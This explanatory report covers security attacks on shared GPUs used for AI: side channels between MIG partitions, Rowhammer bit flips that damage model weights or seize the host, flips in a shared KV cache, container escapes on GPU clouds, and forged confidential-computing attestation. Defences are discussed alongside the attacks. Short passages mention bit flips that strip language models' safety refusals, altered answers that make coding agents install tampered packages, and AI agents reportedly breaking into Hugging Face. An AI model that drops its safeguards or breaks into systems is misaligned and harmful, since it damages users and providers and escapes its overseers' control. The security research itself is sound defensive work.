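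MIG blocks many of these attacks because tenants in different partitions no longer share the parts that leaked. However, Zhang and colleagues found that all the partitions still shared the largest of the caches in which a GPU keeps recent translations of memory addresses. Two programs in different partitions on a commercial cloud could pass messages by filling this cache and timing their own reads, at up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. In a preliminary test, a spy could also tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using.

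*Behind Bars* found a leak in the L2 cache, even though MIG does divide that cache between partitions. Memory barriers are instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On NVIDIA's H100, launching a task on the GPU issues barriers that reach the L2 cache of every partition and slow one kind of read there by about 0.7%. A 1.3-billion-parameter model launches about 19,000 tasks to answer one prompt, and each model's launches have a distinct timing pattern. From these patterns, the researchers could identify the running model from among 20 with about 94% accuracy. For one model, they also determined the exact length of 97.4% of answers between 30 and 100 tokens long.

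That attack also needs the victim to process one request at a time. The researchers argue that this is common on MIG partitions, which suit lightly used models, while services with many users need more hardware and larger batches. The spying did not work on the older A100, where launching a task does not issue these barriers.

NVIDIA has tended to respond to such reports by improving its next generation of chips. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA said it had mitigated the address-translation leak in the H100's generation. NVIDIA also told them that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better, which weakens the signal their own attack relies on, but gave no details of any fix for the H100. Customers on older chips may therefore remain exposed while providers keep those chips in service.

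### How a leaked architecture helps a black-box attacker

Someone who can only query a hosted model has to guess which model it is, but a side channel can reveal it. This helps an attacker most when the weights are public, because they can then download the model and prepare attacks with white-box access. All 20 models in *Behind Bars* came from Hugging Face, so an attacker could have done this with any of them.

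If the victim has fine-tuned a public model on private data, the attacker can get only the original. Attacks developed on the original may still work on the fine-tuned model, and the original may also suggest what the service is for. If the victim designed its own model, a classifier trained on 20 public models can't name it and may wrongly pick the closest match. The layer sizes that *Leaky DNN* recovered would be more useful then, because the attacker could use them to build a similar model and train it on the service's answers.

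Some services also send easy and hard questions to different models. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that a spy who sees which model answered learns something about the question.

### Defences

The most reliable fix for PAGE404 is to give each partition its own counters, but that requires new hardware. NVIDIA could also isolate each partition's use of the driver. Giving each tenant a separate driver might only move the delay to the program that coordinates the drivers. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite *MIGraine* (2026), which found leaks through page faults between MIG partitions even when each tenant had a separate virtual GPU.

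Tenants can do less. Gu and colleagues suggest running a second program in another partition that issues memory barriers at random, or combining many short GPU tasks into fewer long ones. Running the second program means paying for another partition, and combining tasks means rewriting software that often depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries. Monitoring tools that look for spies in the GPU's performance counters are unlikely to help, because MIG gives each partition its own counters, so a tool in one partition can't see a spy in another.

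Renting the whole GPU removes these neighbours. It also avoids faults in MIG's software, such as the flaw described in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197*, which could corrupt data or hang the GPU when an administrator changed the partitions. Renting the whole GPU matters even more if a neighbour can flip bits in the GPU's memory, since the neighbour could then change data as well as spy on it.

### How often strangers share a GPU

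In all these experiments, the researchers supplied both the spy and the victim. They ran the *Behind Bars* tests entirely on their own machines. The PAGE404 tests used CloudLab, a platform for academic research, and a GH200 at the cloud provider Lambda. Zhang and colleagues' covert channel and the NVBleed attack are the clearest demonstrations on commercial clouds.

Jin and colleagues attacked a different kind of sharing, in which virtual machines take turns on one GPU and each has its own share of the memory. On a laboratory server, their spy identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites a neighbour was visiting. NVIDIA decided this was not a bug, but said its newer GPUs would isolate address translation better.

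They list Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as companies that rent out shares of a GPU in this way. Providers generally do not publish how many customers use such machines, so Jin and colleagues looked at where Azure offers them. One series was available in five regions in 2022 and in 48 by 2025. This suggests growing demand, but it does not show how often two customers share a GPU, since a customer who rents a third of one may be its only user.

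Jin and colleagues also recorded signals on Azure and Alibaba Cloud and found little noise. They argue that spying is therefore easier on real clouds than laboratory tests might suggest, because GPUs are expensive, few tenants share each one, and customers release them as soon as they finish. But a quiet GPU may also have no victim to spy on. None of these GPU studies reports how often an attacker can end up sharing hardware with a chosen victim, which Ristenpart and colleagues measured on Amazon's cloud in 2009.

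## Flipping bits in a shared GPU's memory

A tenant who shares a GPU's memory chips with a stranger risks having their data changed, which is worse than having it spied on. Reading one part of a memory chip very rapidly can flip bits in another part, an effect called Rowhammer that attackers have used against CPU memory for over a decade. Researchers at the University of Toronto brought it to NVIDIA's GPUs in three studies. In 2025 they flipped eight bits on one GPU. A year later they were flipping up to 377,000 bits per gigabyte, and they took over the host server despite the protection that NVIDIA had recommended.

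### How reading one row changes the next

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip must open a whole row to read any cell in it. Each opening makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little charge. Cells also lose charge on their own, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its value flips. The program never accesses the data that changes, so separate address spaces do not prevent the damage.

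Memory makers responded with a defence called target row refresh. The chip keeps a short list of the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers found that they could push the rows used in their attack off the list by opening many others.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) explains why GPUs looked like harder targets. NVIDIA does not publish which addresses belong to which row, so an attacker does not know which rows are neighbours. Reading GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as reading CPU memory, and GPU memory also refreshes more often. A simple program could open rows only about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Getting past the built-in defence meant dividing those openings among 20 rows, which left about 5,000 per row. The weakest cell the researchers later found needed about 12,300 to flip.

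But GPUs run thousands of threads at once. The researchers opened rows about seven times as fast by reading from many threads in parallel. They worked out the row layout from small differences in read times.

### A single bit in a model's weights

The researchers tested the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. Cloud providers also rent out this GPU. With error correction turned off, the researchers searched four banks (separate blocks of rows) for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. They found none on an A100 server GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

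An attacker can damage a model only if one of its weights is stored in a weak cell. In the experiment, the attacker and victim took turns on the GPU, and both used a popular memory manager that immediately reuses memory a program releases. The attacker found a weak cell in their own memory and released the block containing it, and the victim's model then loaded into that block.

Flipping a single bit cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to 0.1% or less, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 labels. Before the flip, they had scored between 57% and 80%.

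The reason lies in how computers store fractions. The 16-bit format in these models uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M, and the value is:

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and M is 0. If the top exponent bit flips, E becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a zero in that position, so nearly all of a model's weights are vulnerable in the same way. For weights between −1 and 1, the flip multiplies the value by 65,536, making it so large that the other values the model adds to it have little effect on the sum.

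Flips in most bit positions do far less damage. If the lowest fraction bit flips, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005. The researchers tested four of their eight flips on the models. Two hit the top exponent bit and destroyed the models' accuracy, while the other two hit the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The headline results are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy accuracy.

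An operator would soon notice a classifier that does no better than chance, but targeted flips can do subtler harm. *PrisonBreak* (2025), which the Toronto group cites, made language models drop their safety refusals with at most 25 flips.

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and in July 2025 advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flip. It is off by default on the A6000, where it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' tests. These losses give a provider that sells GPU time by the hour a reason to keep it off.

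### From one flipped bit to the whole server

Because an attacker can flip so few bits, it is better to target something more valuable than a weight. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targets the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. Page tables keep one tenant's program out of another's data, and NVIDIA's GPUs store them in the same memory chips as everything else.

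If an entry in the attacker's page table points 100 megabytes into memory, flipping one particular bit of that entry adds 16 megabytes, so it points to 116 instead. If another piece of the attacker's page table is there, the attacker can rewrite it with ordinary instructions and make their own addresses point anywhere on the GPU. The researchers found ways to make the driver put page tables in both places. Of the 34 flips they found on an A6000, nine were suitable. Finding each suitable flip took about three hours, and the attack itself then took 17 seconds on average.

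An attacker with this access can copy a model's weights directly instead of working them out from its answers. The researchers copied the weights of language models of about 16 gigabytes in a minute and a half, which would have taken months over the covert channel between GPU partitions. They used the copies only to identify which of four model families a victim was running, and this took another 15 minutes. They did not rebuild a working model, but a complete copy of the weights is most of what a thief would need to do so.

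They also stole encryption keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC library. Each key stays in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. In another test, they changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does the matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of the same five image classifiers fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. An operator who checks the weights for tampering would find none, because the damage is in code that users cannot normally inspect.

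The attack then spreads from the GPU to its host server. A GPU can read and write parts of the server's main memory. Servers can limit this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts each device to the regions assigned to it. NVIDIA's driver shares some of those regions with the GPU and uses the data there without checking it. By writing false data into these regions, the researchers made the driver corrupt the operating system's memory and gained root access, which gives an attacker full control of the server and every container on it.

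*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes GDDRHammer and GeForge, attacks that two other teams developed independently at about the same time. Both also reach the host by corrupting the GPU's page tables. Both need the IOMMU to be off, which Schneier says is the default in BIOS settings. GeForge also flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, so the weakness is not confined to workstation models.

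The researchers demonstrated the full GPUBreach attack on only one GPU, and it requires ECC to be off. That condition was realistic, since two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 machines with ECC off by default. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice.

### Why error correction stopped being enough

ECC on these GPUs adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit in each 16-byte group and detects two, but three can go undetected. When an attack produced only a few dozen flips, two of them almost never fell in the same group. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced thousands of times as many, so multiple flips in one group are no longer so unlikely.

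Earlier attacks had wasted much of their effort on the rows that were there only to distract the built-in defence. The researchers found out how the GPU merges repeated reads of the same row, and that the defence acts much less often than they had assumed. They used both findings to open the rows that mattered 6.6 times as often. The table compares the published attacks on the A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker gained | Protection in use |
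|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Power to damage a neighbour's model | None |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host | None |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host | IOMMU |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host | None |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |

At these rates, the GPUBreach attack on an A6000 without ECC took 1.1 minutes, down from nearly 22 hours including the search for a suitable flip.

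The researchers hammered four banks on each of four GPU models, again with ECC off. They tested between a quarter and half a gigabyte per card and calculated the rates per gigabyte from those results.

| GPU | Flips found | Flips per gigabyte | Groups of 16 bytes with two flips | With three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
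| A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

Chance explains most of the 387 double flips. The tested part of the A6000 contained about 34 million groups of 16 bytes. If the 57,247 flips were spread at random, about 49 pairs would share a group, and the researchers found 53. The expected number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. With the 22 flips that the 2025 method found in the same test, the chance of any pair was about 7 in a million. ECC worked well against the earlier attacks only because flips were rare.

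The researchers then turned ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards did not allow it. In about four days of hammering, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, or about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset the card. A reset can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so an attacker who kept hammering could take a server down for about five and a half hours a day. The researchers estimate that the A5000 would crash every 20 minutes.

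They also took control of the host with ECC on, in two ways. One relies on three bits flipping in the same group. ECC treats the result as a single flip and wrongly changes a fourth bit that was correct. The program then continues with corrupted data, and no failure is reported. The researchers found one such triple flip in a position where it could corrupt a page table, and used it to gain root access with the IOMMU on.

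Double flips are more common but harder to use, because the hardware detects them. However, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and in that time the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table. The remaining steps of the attack take less than a millisecond. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were suitable. This method works only if the IOMMU is off.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. Finding usable flips without crashing the GPU took about four days, although the attack itself then took under two minutes. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was the only tenant on the GPU, so they did not show an attacker reading another tenant's data with ECC on. The evidence that the attack works against ECC and the IOMMU together comes from one triple flip on one card. The A5000 produced two triple flips in half as much memory, which suggests that other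 cards could be easier to attack.

### NVIDIA's second notice

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026 and kept it secret until August at the company's request. NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The company still recommends ECC, now combined with the IOMMU, and tells operators to watch the GPU's error reports and restrict programs they do not trust. In an alert, OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, says that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem and advises administrators to deal with shared GDDR6 systems first.

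Turning on the IOMMU is worthwhile because it blocks attacks that rely on double flips. Monitoring errors should also help, since a hammering program causes a burst of corrected errors while it searches. But Lin and colleagues warn that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a triple flip may never appear as a failure.

Restricting untrusted programs would work, but a provider cannot do that and still rent shares of a GPU to strangers. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU among tenants who do not trust one another. They planned to release their code on 15 November, so operators should assume that other people can now repeat the attack.

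Lasting fixes need changes to the memory, the GPU or the driver. Memory chips could count how often programs open each row, which would replace the short list that attackers can overflow. GPUs could use stronger ECC, but it would take up more memory and slow them down. NVIDIA could change its driver to keep page tables away from customers' data and to check everything the GPU sends to the host. These driver changes would block the published routes to root access, but an attacker could still damage another customer's model weights.

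### Flips in a shared prompt cache

An attacker could also target a language model's KV cache instead of its weights. With prompt caching, all requests that begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, read one copy of it in the KV cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) reports software simulations in which a single wrong bit in that copy changed other users' answers. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to flip bits in a chosen block of a KV cache.

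The cache usually stores numbers in a different 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and only seven for the fraction. If the top exponent bit flips, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the answer often turns into gibberish. But flips in 13 of the 16 positions almost always left the answers fluent. In one example, a flip changed a model's examples of atoms from hydrogen and helium to hydrogen and oxygen. Only answers to requests that used the damaged block changed, so the problem would not show up in other customers' answers. The damage did not fade over the next 100 requests, which was as long as the researchers tracked each flip.

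A changed answer may still be right. In November 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often a flip turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table gives the results for the top fraction bit, where a flip turns 0.5 into 0.75:

| Task | Right answers that changed | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python programming problems | 13% | 0.29% |
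| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% |

Programming answers often changed but usually still worked, while more than half of the trivia answers that changed were wrong. The multiple-choice figure needs a correction because changing which requests shared a batch made 1.5% of those answers wrong without any bit flips.

The bit flips did nearly all their harm on questions that the model sometimes got wrong without them. In the trivia test, all the harm was limited to 11% of the questions. Users would therefore see only a few more mistakes of a familiar kind. In a fourth test, the model was told to refuse medical questions. Eleven of 30 flips made it refuse and then add a medical claim, but this happened on only two of the 89 questions.

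A flip at a random place in the cache is of little use to an attacker. If a million users asked trivia questions that the model would normally get right, about 3,000 would get a wrong answer because of the flip, and only while the damaged block stayed in the cache. An attacker would gain far more by spending the same effort on page tables. As a defence, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the engine compute a checksum (a short number derived from the data) for each shared block and compare it before every use. This detects any single flipped bit, limits the damage to one batch, and barely slows the engine. A separate cache salt for each customer would also limit how far a flip could spread.

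### Which services are exposed

All the flips in these studies were on GPUs with GDDR6 memory from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Lin and colleagues also ran GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory in each of a range of other GPUs and found no flips. These included the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, the newer Ada series of workstation cards, and the A30, which uses a different kind of memory called HBM. These GPUs may have a different built-in defence, which a better attack could still overcome, or they may not be vulnerable at all.

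Large language-model services mostly run on server GPUs such as the H100, which use HBM. Nobody in this series of studies has flipped a bit in a GPU's HBM, so the published attacks do not threaten these services. Many HBM chips also contain their own error correction, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs turn it on automatically where they support it. Server GPUs since the A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so a double flip need not crash every tenant's program. MIG gives each partition separate memory channels, which keeps a neighbour's data out of the banks an attacker can hammer.

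HBM may still be vulnerable. Error correction inside the chip hides single flips from researchers as well as attackers, so a test may cause flips without detecting them. In laboratory tests of HBM2, an older type, bits flipped after about 20,000 openings, not far above the 12,300 on the A6000. Attacks on CPU memory have already defeated error correction inside the chips. NVIDIA's 2025 notice suggested that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs might be affected, and the Toronto researchers have not tested their page-table attack on MIG partitions.

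The big services have a second, stronger protection because the attacker has to run their own code on the GPU, which a customer who only sends prompts to a chatbot cannot do. The exposed services are those that let strangers run programs on shared Ampere workstation cards, such as cheaper GPU clouds that use time-slicing and university clusters used by many research groups.

Renting out only whole GPUs does not protect the provider, because a customer's program can still hammer the card's memory and try to take over the host. A company's own server is also at risk, because a tampered software package with GPU access could go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

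## Breaking out of containers on GPU clouds, and encrypting against the host

An attacker can sometimes take control of a GPU server without flipping bits in its memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, tested GPU clouds from April to July 2026. On one cloud, its testers exploited old software and bad settings to run commands inside another customer's part of the system. The testers controlled both customer accounts, so the test harmed nobody.

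*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published on 30 August, reports security tests of 32 clusters (groups of linked servers) at 25 providers. A "neocloud" is a company that mainly rents out GPUs. The testers looked only for bad settings and known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

### What the testers could reach

The mildest failures revealed information about other customers without exposing their data. One provider gave each customer a dashboard of its own machines, but all the dashboards fetched their figures with a key that could read every customer's logs and metrics. With that key, the testers could see how busy other customers' GPUs were, what their projects were called, and how many requests their vLLM servers were handling. The customers included banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. An attacker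 who wants to overload a shared vLLM server normally has to estimate its load from the timing of responses to their own requests, but with this key they would have seen much of that load directly.

Other providers had misconfigured InfiniBand, the fast network that links GPU servers. On one network, the testers could list 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. On another, they could find 80 machines, although their own four could not reach one another in a basic test.

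The most serious case combined several ordinary mistakes. The provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster, but the customers' containers ran on shared servers. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. Rules that should have blocked network traffic between customers did not take effect. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that starts containers on each server, was reachable from the public internet.

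These mistakes created three possible routes for one customer to reach another. The testers built an attack for one route in an afternoon and used it against a second account that the provider had set up for them. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster.

### Rewriting a model's answers

Another customer on that system was an inference provider that sold access to open models, both directly and through OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues conclude that any tenant could have attacked it. In their summary, they say they read other tenants' data, including data on public inference services, but in their detailed account they describe attacking only their own second account. The danger to the provider's users is therefore inferred, but the evidence for it is strong because the provider ran on the same badly separated infrastructure.

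Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider, but the inference engine has to work on plain text. Someone who can run commands where the provider handles requests can therefore read each prompt and answer, and can change an answer before the server encrypts it. The user's software would still see a valid connection to the right company, so its usual security checks would not detect the change.

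An attacker who can alter a model's answers is particularly dangerous to people who use coding agents, because an agent carries out instructions in those answers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a charting library to a program. The model replies with the correct installation command, but the attacker replaces it with one that installs a tampered copy. An agent that runs commands without asking would install that copy on the developer's computer. Breaking into one inference provider could thus give an attacker access to many of its customers' computers.

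A developer can limit the damage by approving commands, or by running the agent on a machine that holds no passwords or valuable files, but neither precaution keeps the prompts private.

### vCluster's reply and the audit's limits

vCluster's maker replied on 10 September in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). The company says the provider had used Shared Nodes mode, in which each customer gets separate software for managing containers but the containers run on shared servers. vCluster's documentation recommends this mode only for groups that trust one another, such as departments of one company. For strangers, it recommends Private Nodes, which gives each customer its own servers or virtual machines.

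vCluster sells products that help providers set up private nodes, so the argument suits its business. SemiAnalysis agrees, however, that the provider ignored the documentation. The reply also supports the audit's worst finding, because vCluster helped that provider choose a safer design before the article appeared.

The audit's main weakness for customers is that it does not name the providers behind the serious failures. It also does not say how many of the 25 had each flaw, so readers cannot check the claim in its title that "most" neoclouds have poor security. SemiAnalysis benefits from the attention an alarming result attracts. It sells research and publishes a rating of GPU clouds, and the article advertises the rating's next edition and a free security checker.

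When some providers responded slowly or angrily, the firm pressured them by telling their customers and investors about the flaws. It reports that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a second check.

The audit probably understates the problems at the providers it tested. A provider could pass these tests and still have flaws that nobody has published. Most providers knew they were giving a cluster to a reviewer, so they had a reason to prepare it well.

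### A setup program that trusted the customer's container

One published flaw, NVIDIAScape, let a customer escape from a container. A container must be connected to the server's driver before it can use a GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes this connection with a setup program that runs on the server itself, with full administrator rights, just before the container starts. The cloud-security company Wiz explains in *NVIDIAScape* that this program accepted settings from the customer's container.

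The settings were environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. One standard Linux variable tells a program to load extra code. The setup program was working in the container's folder of files, so it could find code that the customer had put there. A customer could therefore supply the code and the setting that loaded it, and the server would run the code as administrator.

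Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to NVIDIA in May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin. Its severity score is 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA published a bulletin on 15 July and fixed the toolkit in version 1.17.8, which stops the container's settings from reaching the setup program. Operators who could not upgrade could switch off the faulty step. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation in its assessment the week of the bulletin, which is included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

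Nine to twelve months after the fix, the SemiAnalysis testers found servers at several providers that still had the flaw. Their test code escaped from the container and gained administrator rights on the virtual machine underneath, and the testers stopped there. They also claim breakouts from virtual machines in their summary, but they don't describe one in the detailed account.

The damage from a container escape depends on who else is using the virtual machine. If a provider runs ten customers' containers in one virtual machine, a single escape exposes all ten. If the virtual machine holds only one customer's containers, the attacker needs a second flaw to get out of it and reach another customer. Wiz recommends putting at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers, because flaws in container software keep recurring. It had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit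 a year earlier.

### Uploading a model as an attack

Services that run customers' own models face the same danger even if customers never ask to run programs. Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a malicious Pickle model to Hugging Face, whose servers ran the code. They also ran code on the servers of Replicate, another model host, by uploading a malicious container. Wiz says an attacker could have used this access to Replicate to reach sensitive customer data.

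Model formats that store only numbers prevent attackers from running code through pickle files. A service that accepts whole containers still has to run whatever they contain, so it needs to isolate each one strongly. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but according to Nanos and colleagues, they entered through dataset processing, not model serving.

### What a dedicated server still shares

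The largest AI companies rent whole servers to avoid sharing them with other customers, and Nanos and colleagues say these companies generally give the cloud provider only read access to their systems. But they still share the provider's networks, storage, monitoring and administrators. At one provider, staff could use a single key to get administrator access to every server in the testers' cluster.

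A dedicated server can also carry something over from its previous customer. Many GPU servers have BlueField network cards, which have their own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use these cards to keep customers' networks apart. By default, NVIDIA's design trusts the server's administrator, who on a rented server is often the customer. The testers checked only a few providers for this problem, and at one they found a server with an open link from the customer's side to the card.

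A customer might use such a link to reach the controls that separate them from other customers. They might also install altered software on the card, and wiping the server's disk would not remove it. The testers did not carry out either attack. Providers can prevent both by switching the card to a mode that treats the server as untrusted and reinstalling the card's software before each new customer.

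### Keeping secrets from the host

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer even if the host's operator is hostile or an intruder has taken over the host by escaping from a container or flipping bits. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied how it works on NVIDIA's H100. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, a feature of recent Intel and AMD processors. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have, so the host can read only encrypted data.

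The GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so its own memory stays unencrypted, and a hardware firewall stops the host from reading it. Data that travels between the two protected areas passes through a shared region of main memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first. The receiver decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it.

The customer also needs to know that the machine at the other end really has these protections. Attestation provides a signed proof of what is running:

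1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing fingerprints of the code. It signs a report of 64 such measurements with a key derived from the burned-in secret.
3. A checking program follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
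4. The processor produces its own signed report on the software that started the virtual machine.

A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes both checks. A customer can likewise refuse to send a prompt until the checks succeed.

Gu and colleagues found that commands between the processor and the GPU were encrypted, but much of their metadata was not. The host could follow the state of these commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. The time that large transfers took also revealed their size. The researchers did not recover prompts or weights this way. They could not assess one important data path because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

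Confidential computing also protects only against the host, while many attacks on an inference service come from its ordinary users. Anyone with an account can still query a protected model, so distillation, altered images and decoy problems work as before. If users share a prompt cache, response times still reveal what others have sent, and a network observer can still measure encrypted packets. The operator can also switch the service off, since the design does not guarantee availability.

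Attestation can show which versions of vLLM and other software a virtual machine is running, but not that they are free of faults. If an operator runs several customers' containers in one confidential virtual machine, a container escape still exposes them all. A kubelet inside that machine would also still carry out commands from an attacker who could reach it. Operators therefore still need single-tenant virtual machines and careful configuration.

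### What the protection costs

Measured slowdowns range from about 1% to 40%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested an H100 at ETH Zurich. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one on Google Cloud for a subsidiary of Mozilla. Two studies of the newer Blackwell GPUs come from people at companies that sell confidential computing: Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*.

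| GPU | Study | Loss of throughput | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Chrapek and Copik | 4% to 8% | Smaller loss with bigger batches and longer inputs |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | 15% and 17.5% | Two models at fixed request rates |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | About 1% to 3% | Software adjusted for confidential mode |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 30% to 40% | Unadjusted software or unfavourable workloads |
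| B300 | Yin and Wang | 13% to 27% | Before the researchers' adjustments |

Both Blackwell studies found that the slowdown comes from moving data and commands, not from calculation, so their results differ less than they seem to. On the B300, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but data transfer from main memory to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second in the simplest arrangement.

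Giving the GPU many small jobs is also slow in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds to submit a job normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. They then imitated a decode step that submitted about 181 jobs, which took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one job, the times were 2.5 and 2.6 milliseconds, so an operator who makes this change can avoid most of the slowdown.

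Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their performance if the software stays the same. A fixed delay of 1 millisecond adds 10% to a 10-millisecond step but 25% to a 4-millisecond step. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same software lost about 10% on a smaller Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300. Changing one vLLM setting recovered 57% of one such loss. Their B300 figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

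The Google Cloud test is a useful guide for an operator who makes no adjustments. The two models would have needed about 18% and 21% more GPUs to produce the same number of tokens per second, and users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

Customers can already rent such machines. Microsoft Azure was the first cloud to offer confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, according to Su in *Now in General Availability*. Google Cloud also offers them, and Wang and colleagues ran their test there. Google's newer version uses Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 cards. StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand AI Hypercomputer Platform at Next 2026* (2026) describes it as the first confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs in a public cloud. It was still in preview in July, according to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026).

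Very large models need several GPUs, which complicates attestation. On the B300, an operator can give a confidential customer a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs that share a switch with other customers' groups. The customer can verify the GPUs, but Yin and Wang point out that the operator runs the software controlling the switch, and attestation does not yet cover that software or its routing tables.

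### Forging the proof

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the attestation (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering, whereas earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

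The attack works because Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer who cannot read the data can still tell when a value repeats. Suppose a program processes a secret key four bits at a time, using each group of bits to look up one of 16 prepared values in a table. An attacker who knows the encrypted form of each value can recognise which one the program fetched and work out those four bits of the key.

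Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel signing key in this way from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false reports for unprotected software. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. A chat application running without protection then passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. They did not need to break the GPU's own key, because NVIDIA's system also depends on the processor's proof.

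The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes. This requirement stops a passing thief but not a dishonest operator, who already has that control and is the party confidential computing is supposed to guard against. A co-tenant who takes over the host through software can't insert the device, so confidential computing still protects against the intruders in most other attacks on shared GPUs.

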